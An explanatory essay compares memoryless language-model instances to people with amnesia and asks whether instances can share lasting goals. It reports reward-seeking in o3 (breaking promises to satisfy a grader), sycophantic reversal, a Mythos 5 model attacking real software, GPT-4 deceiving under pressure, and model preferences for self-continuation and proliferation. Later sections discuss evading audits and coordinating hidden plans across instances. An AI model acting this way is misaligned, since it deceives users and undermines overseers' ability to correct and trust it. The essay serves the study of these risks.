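### Who has made the comparison, and why

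In a January 2023 blog post, *Memento and Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared ChatGPT to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*. Shelby can't form new memories after an attack, so he relies on notes, photographs and tattoos he has left for himself. Barak also referred readers to a book about H.M. At the time, ChatGPT's context window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

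Barak wanted to show how much notes could help. He asked ChatGPT, whose training had ended in 2021, for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final, and the poem named neither team. After he gave it a summary of the match, its next poem mentioned Argentina, France and the main goalscorers.

He also blamed amnesia when ChatGPT argued, at his request, that there are only finitely many prime numbers. It stopped once he added summaries of web pages on the subject. But amnesia is a poor explanation for this mistake, because Euclid proved over 2,000 years ago that there are infinitely many primes, and his proof was almost certainly in the training text. A person who learned the proof before becoming amnesic would probably still know it.

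Barak's most useful point for the study of goals is that a worker who can see only a little information at a time could still complete a computation of any length. Computer scientists have known this for decades. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works from a small internal state and whatever it is reading at that moment, and stores everything else on a tape. Techniques such as error-correcting codes can also make up for some mistakes. So a small window doesn't in principle prevent a model from completing a long project if it has a reliable record outside the window, though a particular model may not keep records that reliable.

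In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to young entrepreneurs that June, Karpathy (2025) used the comparison to explain how to work with models. He said that a new colleague gradually gets to know an organisation and consolidates what they have learned when they sleep. Models do not do this by themselves, so developers have to put whatever the model needs into the context window. Karpathy recommended *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, whose main characters, he joked, have fixed weights and context windows that "get wiped every single morning". In a written version that Latent Space reproduced, he called ChatGPT's memory feature a primitive first remedy.

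Others have used the comparison to point out what models lack. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored models against a well-educated adult on ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall but zero for storing new long-term memories, a failing the paper called "amnesia". *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) compared models to people with anterograde amnesia and argued for models that keep learning after training.

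Natangelo, a doctor in Milan, applied the comparison to goals. His five-part test assesses whether an AI system remains the same conversational partner over time. The parts are memory, goals, self-correction, style and opinions, and role. He likens current models to people with Korsakoff syndrome, who can talk fluently but don't retain new experiences, lose track of the order of events and may fill the gaps with plausible inventions. He says the likeness is in how they function, not in what they experience. In his view, the memory failure also impairs the other four parts, including goals.

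Natangelo's main example doesn't support this well. An assistant says that vaccines do not cause autism, but when the user disagrees three turns later, it replies that the user may be right. Its earlier statement is from the same conversation, so the assistant should still have had it in the context window when it gave way. Natangelo partly blames training that rewards answers people like. If so, the assistant has a lasting disposition to please, which is the opposite of having no stable goals.

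Natangelo also counts two different things as goal persistence: keeping to an objective from an earlier session, which is an intention, and putting accuracy before pleasantness, which is a standing value. Amnesia damages people's new intentions much more than their old values, so evidence that a model loses track of a user's plans would not show that it lacks stable values. Natangelo proposes the test but does not run it, and he offers several real incidents only as illustrations.

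### Differences that matter for goals

Unlike H.M., K.C. and Clive Wearing, a model has no years of normal memory in which its values could have formed. The many events described in its training text happened to people, not to the model.

Developmental amnesia is therefore a closer human parallel, although *A consequence of failed sequential learning* (2026) notes that the first patients described with the condition all had some episodic memory. A model's weights stay fixed, so it is more like someone who grew up with developmental amnesia and then also lost the ability to learn new facts and habits.

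This makes models interesting for a question the human cases leave open: whether values can form in someone who has never remembered an event. Boyle and Blomkvist distinguish explaining how something could work from explaining how it actually works in people or animals. A model with stable values would show that a system can acquire them without remembering events, but not that a child could.

The model's values also have a different source. H.M. presumably acquired his concern for other people from his family, school and work. A model acquires its dispositions from text and from further training that rewards some answers over others. Its developers choose what to reward and can retrain it if they dislike the result, whereas K.C.'s doctors had no such control over what he cared about. Researchers can also edit particular facts in the weights, but according to Salehjahromi and colleagues,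 no method guarantees that an edit will change nothing else. Despite these differences, a disposition in the weights affects every new instance without the instance having to recall the training that produced it, much as Wearing did not have to recall falling in love.

A company can also run many instances of a model at once, each with the same weights but a different context window. Information in one instance's window is not available to the others unless they share a record. No patient has been in this position, because a person with amnesia has only one body.

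Patients' bodies and surroundings give them some continuity. They get hungry again, wake up in a familiar room and receive visits from people who remember yesterday. An instance of a language model has only what users and software send it, so nothing will prompt it to resume an unfinished task that its context window doesn't mention. Developers can supply some of these prompts. A half-written program shows the instance where to continue, as a half-painted fence shows a patient. Many assistants also accept a standing instruction, which the user writes once and the software adds to every chat, though the software doesn't notice when the instruction no longer applies, as a good carer would. Vonk (2026) reports in *Which AI assistant?* that ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters for this instruction on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans.

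### Memory in current systems

By late 2026, a model without memory between sessions is only one of several common arrangements. Vonk found in September that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity could all carry information from one conversation to another. Claude did so by default on every personal plan, while Gemini did so only on personal accounts that kept a certain setting on. In June, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's memory so that it can revise stored information over time (Gangwar, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, 2026). If this works well, ChatGPT should be less likely to end up like HCM, whose expectations were years out of date.

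Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can keep more detailed records. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on the subject and report that developers still usually build agents to reset after each task. They also describe a growing class of "always-on" agents, which keep their identity between sessions, store information they can change, and use that information in later actions. An always-on agent may run only once a day, as long as it reads its records when it starts. Running constantly is not enough if the agent discards everything between requests.

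Some of these records serve as prospective memory. A list of open commitments records what the agent has to do, and a stored trigger, such as a date or an incoming message, prompts it to act at the right time. The man who went out for milk needed both. Another survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also describes systems that store lessons from earlier tasks, which lets an agent improve with practice without changing its weights.

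Experiments with other kinds of AI suggest that stored events help with projects. Boyle and Blomkvist describe an agent in a simulated world that could reliably fetch a key, do an unrelated task, open a door to see a coloured square, do another unrelated task and then press the button of the same colour. Another agent with a similar memory did worse because it could not credit earlier steps for a later reward, so memory alone was not enough. Boyle and Blomkvist suggest that episodic memory may also help people plan without imagining the future. If they are right, someone like K.C. could have trouble with projects for reasons unrelated to his inability to imagine the future.

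Nearly all of this memory is still a set of notes. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes models as largely static once companies release them, and tests a way to change that. Between periods of use, the experimental model transfers what it has learned from its context window into more lasting weights, then practises on material it generates. A model that did this routinely would no longer resemble a patient with anterograde amnesia. For now, someone who turns off an assistant's memory, or writes a program that saves nothing between requests, still gets an instance with only its weights and the text in its context window.

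## Whether model instances without shared memory can share enduring goals

An instance of a model that runs on Friday has the same weights as one that ran on Monday, but no memory of it. K.C. cared about his future without remembering a single day of his past, so Friday's instance might likewise have the same goals as Monday's. The argument from amnesia to models can be set out in steps:

1. People can keep standing values after losing episodic memory.
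2. Semantic and procedural memory carry those values.
3. A model's weights can carry dispositions in the same way.
4. All instances of a model have the same weights.
5. Therefore, separate instances can share lasting goals without sharing memories.

The opening premise has the best support. K.C. chose larger, later rewards about as often as healthy people did, and Clive Wearing missed his wife when he couldn't see her. But both men had formed their values before they developed amnesia. Developmental amnesia, which begins early in life, is a closer parallel to a model, but there is less evidence about the values of people who have it.

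The amnesia studies don't show that semantic and procedural memory are enough on their own to sustain enduring goals. The case for their role rests partly on elimination, since K.C. had no episodic memory and something else must have preserved his values. Some of that may not have been memory at all, because patients' bodies and surroundings also give them continuity.

A model's weights can store facts and skills. A standing value is partly a tendency to choose in a certain way, so there is no obvious reason why weights couldn't store one too. The patients with amnesia show that lasting goals are possible without episodic memory, but only experiments on models can establish whether a particular model has them.

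Instances with identical weights can still have different goals, because each instance also responds to its context window. A model told to act as a pushy salesman will behave differently from the same model told to act as a patient teacher. A value belongs to the model, and not just to the role, only if it shows up in many different contexts. Instances can share a goal without knowing about each other, just as two strangers can both want their town's river to be clean without ever meeting.

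### Rankings that hold across separate runs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for shared values by asking models thousands of separate questions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of these outcomes by answering only "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

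The researchers sampled the answers independently, so no instance could see what the others had chosen, and memory could not explain any consistency among the answers. This is a stricter test than the patients faced when they chose between chocolate bars or foods, because each patient made a whole series of choices and could carry a mood, or a vague feeling about a bar, from one to the next.

To see whether one ranking could explain the answers, Mazeika and colleagues gave every outcome an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for some wavering. The chance of choosing x over y is then

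P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. Suppose both outcomes have a spread of 0.5. If their averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better one about 92 per cent of the time. If they differ by only 0.2, the figure falls to about 61 per cent. Like the patients' choices, a model's answers should waver mostly between options of similar value.

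The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with an average of 6 per cent for the epilepsy patients choosing chocolate. The comparison is loose, because a parrot and a change in the law are probably easier to rank than two chocolate bars. But separate instances probably could not agree this well without something in common.

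Two further results suggest that this common factor is in the weights. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict an outcome's value from the numbers inside the network as it processed the description. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios it had not trained on. Since the retraining changed the model's rankings by changing its weights, the weights almost certainly help to produce those rankings.

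Different models also tended to agree more as they became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. Even instances of different companies' models may therefore have similar rankings.

The same method produced a discounting curve for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months, and its choices closely followed the discounting formula that psychologists use for people. The result resembles K.C.'s, but GPT-4o has nothing to spend the money on, and its training text contains many discussions of whether to wait for money. It may have given the answer a typical person would give.

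This worry applies to the other rankings too. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it imitates a consistent person, without the ranking affecting anything else it does. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the test still covered only the models' answers to questions.

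### Whether the rankings affect a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the rankings more rigorously. They first repeated the earlier procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people from a certain country or adopting a certain policy. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit them, so the consistency was not limited to one set of models.

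They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. The model had ranked that outcome near the top in one version and near the bottom in the other. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the promise.

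To check that the judges could detect extra effort, Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways. The percentages leave out ties.

| What the prompt contained | What they compared it with | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to work hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
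| A harmful cause as the prize | No sponsor or prize | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes was no better than chance. Even the promise of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing an essay did not help either. A simple plea did improve their work, so they could evidently have done better.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent ranking of outcomes should not count as evidence that it is motivated to bring about the ones it ranks highly. This is a serious problem for inferring goals from forced choices alone, but it doesn't rule out standing values. A conscientious translator might work equally hard whether her fee went to a cat shelter or a dog shelter, and still prefer to give her own money to the cat shelter. She might also ignore a promise she didn't believe, and a model has little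 reason to believe that a sponsor is waiting for its essay.

People's values often show in what they recommend or refuse to do, not in how hard they try. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found this pattern in models. The models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

The results for harmful causes also suggest that a model's ranking of causes can affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before the judging. The remaining work was still worse. An aversion acquired in training may have affected the writing, but a disturbing prompt could also have made it worse in some other way. The effect was clearest in the grant summaries and uncertain in the failure reports.

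The same doubt applies to some of the human evidence. K.C.'s delayed rewards were imaginary, and nobody tested whether he would work for them. His case is stronger because he also had relationships that had lasted decades. No comparable evidence supports the claim that a model cares about the outcomes it ranks highly.

A consistent order also doesn't guarantee consistent amounts. If a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also estimate that they would pay $7 to swap the pen for the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked judgments of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and found that no single set of values could faithfully summarise them. They asked about other people's preferences, so their result doesn't contradict the rankings, but it suggests caution about precise figures, such as Mazeika and colleagues'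 estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### A disposition that grew during training

Behaviour that changes with the model's beliefs, in whatever way serves the goal, would be better evidence of a goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This could teach the model to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both lead to the same behaviour.

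To separate them, the researchers took saved versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that did not include safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then did a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often they broke it, over about 300 attempts in each condition.

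| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

What the copies had learned about the grader therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. In another set of tests, the documents were about trivial choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved, so training had not just made the model more responsive to documents in general.

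The invented documents were not in the context window during the task, so every new instance acted on information from them without being able to look them up, much as K.C. knew facts without recalling how he had learned them. The tendency to side with the grader had also come from training that no instance could remember. This is good evidence that weights can encode both a belief and a disposition to act on it, and that a system can acquire such a disposition without episodic memory.

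It is less clear that the disposition is an enduring goal. Højmark and colleagues treat it as depending on context, since a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. An instance that seeks only a high score on its current task has nothing left to pursue when the task ends, but later instances could continue an aim that extends beyond the task. The versions they tested had not had safety training, which might weaken the tendency or merely hide it.

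### Why repeated behaviour is weaker evidence

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model frequently attacked again.

The new instances had no memory of the original attack, so the weights and the situation must have been enough to produce an attack. But this doesn't mean they shared a lasting wish to attack anyone. People with transient amnesia repeat a question because the same confusion keeps prompting it, and instances with the same weights may similarly repeat a response when given the same scenario. The aim may have come from the task, in which case it would end when the task did.

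To tell a goal from a repeated response, researchers need to change the situation. A system with a goal should look for another route if the usual one is blocked, stop if the outcome has already happened, and pursue the same outcome when a very different task offers the chance. The same reasoning separates a woman's knowledge that she hates flying from the tightening of her stomach at the airport. The o3 experiment is stronger evidence than a replay because the researchers changed what the model believed, and its behaviour changed to match.

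Whether instances share a goal or only a fixed response sometimes matters little for safety. A company may run thousands of instances, and a harmful response to a common situation could do damage thousands of times even if the instances have no goal. But the remedy may differ, because removing the trigger would prevent a fixed response, while a system with a goal might find another way to achieve it.

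### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Suppose a model instance running on Monday has the goal that a forest survives. An instance running on Friday can have the same goal, and if either one saves the forest, the goal is achieved for both. The goal is impersonal because it doesn't matter who achieves it.

Now suppose that each instance wants to go on running. Each would describe its goal as "that I continue", but "I" would refer to a different instance each time. Shutting down Monday's instance would defeat its goal but not Friday's. If a company could run only one of them, only one could achieve its goal. Instances with identical weights can therefore have the same disposition but conflicting goals.

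This difference is hard to see in human amnesia because each patient has only one body. When K.C. chose money that would arrive in a year, he would be the one to receive it, even if he forgot the choice. A model instance that chose $2,000 in a year would probably not be running when the money arrived. K.C.'s regard for his own future is therefore poor evidence that an instance could have a future of its own to care about, but better evidence that a system can value later outcomes in general.

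All instances of a model can share some goals about the model itself, because those goals refer to the same weights in every instance. For example, an instance might want its model's weights to stay unchanged, or want the company to keep running copies of the model. An instance with such a goal could even accept its own shutdown if it expected other copies to carry on.

Mazeika and colleagues found several rankings of this sort. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Many models gave moderately high rankings to outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied, and larger models gave lower rankings than smaller ones to futures in which their own preferences had greatly changed. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. It is also unclear what "own wellbeing" refers to for a model. It could mean the wellbeing of the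 instance answering, of all instances together, or of the character the model presents to users. An experimenter could help separate these by offering an instance a choice between its own continuation and that of an identical copy. If it had no preference, its concern would be for the model rather than for that particular instance.

The o3 result raises a similar question. If each instance wants a high score for its own attempt, the instances share a disposition but have separate goals, like students who each want to do well in an exam, and would have no reason to help one another. If they all want the grader to approve of the model, one instance might do something that helps only a later one.

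### Can instances without memory carry out a long plan?

One reassuring view of the risk is that a model's values matter less than its projects, because a model that can't remember what it did yesterday can't easily work towards anything for months. Even a bad disposition would then lead to isolated bad acts and little sustained pursuit of a goal. Human amnesia gives this view some support, because it damages intentions and projects much more than standing values.

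In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) makes a similar point about deception. A system needs no memory to deny every accusation, since it can follow that policy each time someone asks. But to hide a plan with many stages, it has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people. Two suspects in separate rooms can both deny a robbery without agreeing on a story, but if the police ask each where they had dinner, they are likely to give different answers.

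DeChant also suggests that an agent with memory could learn when safety audits happen and what they cover, and so avoid detection. An instance with no records can't compare today's audit with last month's, though it may know from its training text what audits are usually like.

DeChant's experimental evidence is less direct. In a simulation that put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally, the model deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. The scratchpad served as working memory within one run, so the result is little evidence about memory between sessions. But it does show that giving a system somewhere to store its thoughts can change its behavior as well as its capabilities.

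Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, goes further and makes memory part of the definition of an agent. On this account, an agent has a goal, a way of generating plans, a memory that lasts between interactions, and a means of observing and acting on its surroundings. By this definition, a language model that keeps nothing between interactions is not an agent, because it lacks that memory and doesn't pursue goals from one interaction to the next.

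Foster's definition is useful for its purpose, which is to identify systems that need budgets, supervision and a plan for shutting them down. But it fits projects better than standing values, and it can't settle what a memoryless system will do. Imagine a patient who learned nothing after his injury but refused to lie whenever someone asked him to. He would have no memory in Foster's sense and would not count as an agent, yet his honesty would last and would frustrate anyone who wanted him to lie.

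On a more worrying view, instances could carry out a project without remembering it, because each could work out the same plan afresh. This may happen if they have the same weights, want the same outcome and face similar situations. For some projects, such as a half-written program, the next instance can also tell where to continue from the work already done.

How well this works depends on how reliably the instances choose the same plan. Suppose a project needs ten sessions, and each instance independently has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the most obvious plan. The chance that all ten choose it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the figure is about 90 per cent. One departure need not ruin a project, and a later instance may be able to correct it. But plans with many equally good alternatives or no visible traces would be hard to continue this way. Secret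 plans are especially difficult, because the traces that would guide the next instance could also alert the people watching.

A saved file removes most of this difficulty. An instance that reads "steps one to four are finished, do step five" doesn't have to reconstruct the plan or guess how much of it is done. The file can also record what earlier instances told people. A shared disposition helps too, since an instance is more likely to follow a note if it would have pursued the same goal anyway, just as a patient with amnesia is more likely to trust a note that sounds like him.

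The two views therefore disagree less about memory than about which systems people will use. A model that saves nothing, does short unrelated tasks and leaves no traces for later instances has little opportunity to pursue a long project, even if its instances share a goal. There is less reason for reassurance if the model can keep files or works on something that stores its own progress. A lack of memory between sessions also doesn't prevent harm within a single session, when an instance can use its whole context window.

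### What memory would change

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, expects companies to move away from memoryless models for economic reasons. Herd compares a model without lasting memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn the subtleties of the job. Supervising such a worker would be maddening, so companies have a strong incentive to give their agents memory. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Developers have since built always-on agents, which bear out at least part of the prediction.

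Herd is mainly concerned that memory could change how an agent applies its values. A child who already cares about animals may become a vegetarian when she learns that meat comes from killing them. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that some AIs count as people, store that conclusion and treat those AIs differently from then on, without any change to its weights.

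The evidence for this is still weak. Herd mentions reports of ChatGPT claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly helped by its memory feature, but had not investigated them closely. Herd suggests testing the idea by giving agents simple memory systems in text-based worlds and observing whether their beliefs and values shift.

If Herd is right, memory helps instances pursue a project together when they read the same files. But when they keep separate files, each may draw different conclusions from its own experience, and their values could drift apart. Instances with no memory can't drift in this way, because each one starts from the same weights. Their goals might therefore be the most alike, though they would also have the most trouble acting on them.

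Memory could also make agents easier to supervise. Researchers can't yet read a disposition directly from a model's weights, but they can read a file written in plain language. DeChant points out that an agent's history is unusually easy to keep from it, since that history is not on the internet or in the training text. He proposes that people should be able to understand an agent's memories, add or delete them, and separate them from the rest of the system. He also proposes that the agent should not be able to edit its memories, because it might improve the record of what it did instead of doing better. Many always-on agents break that last rule by revising their own notes.
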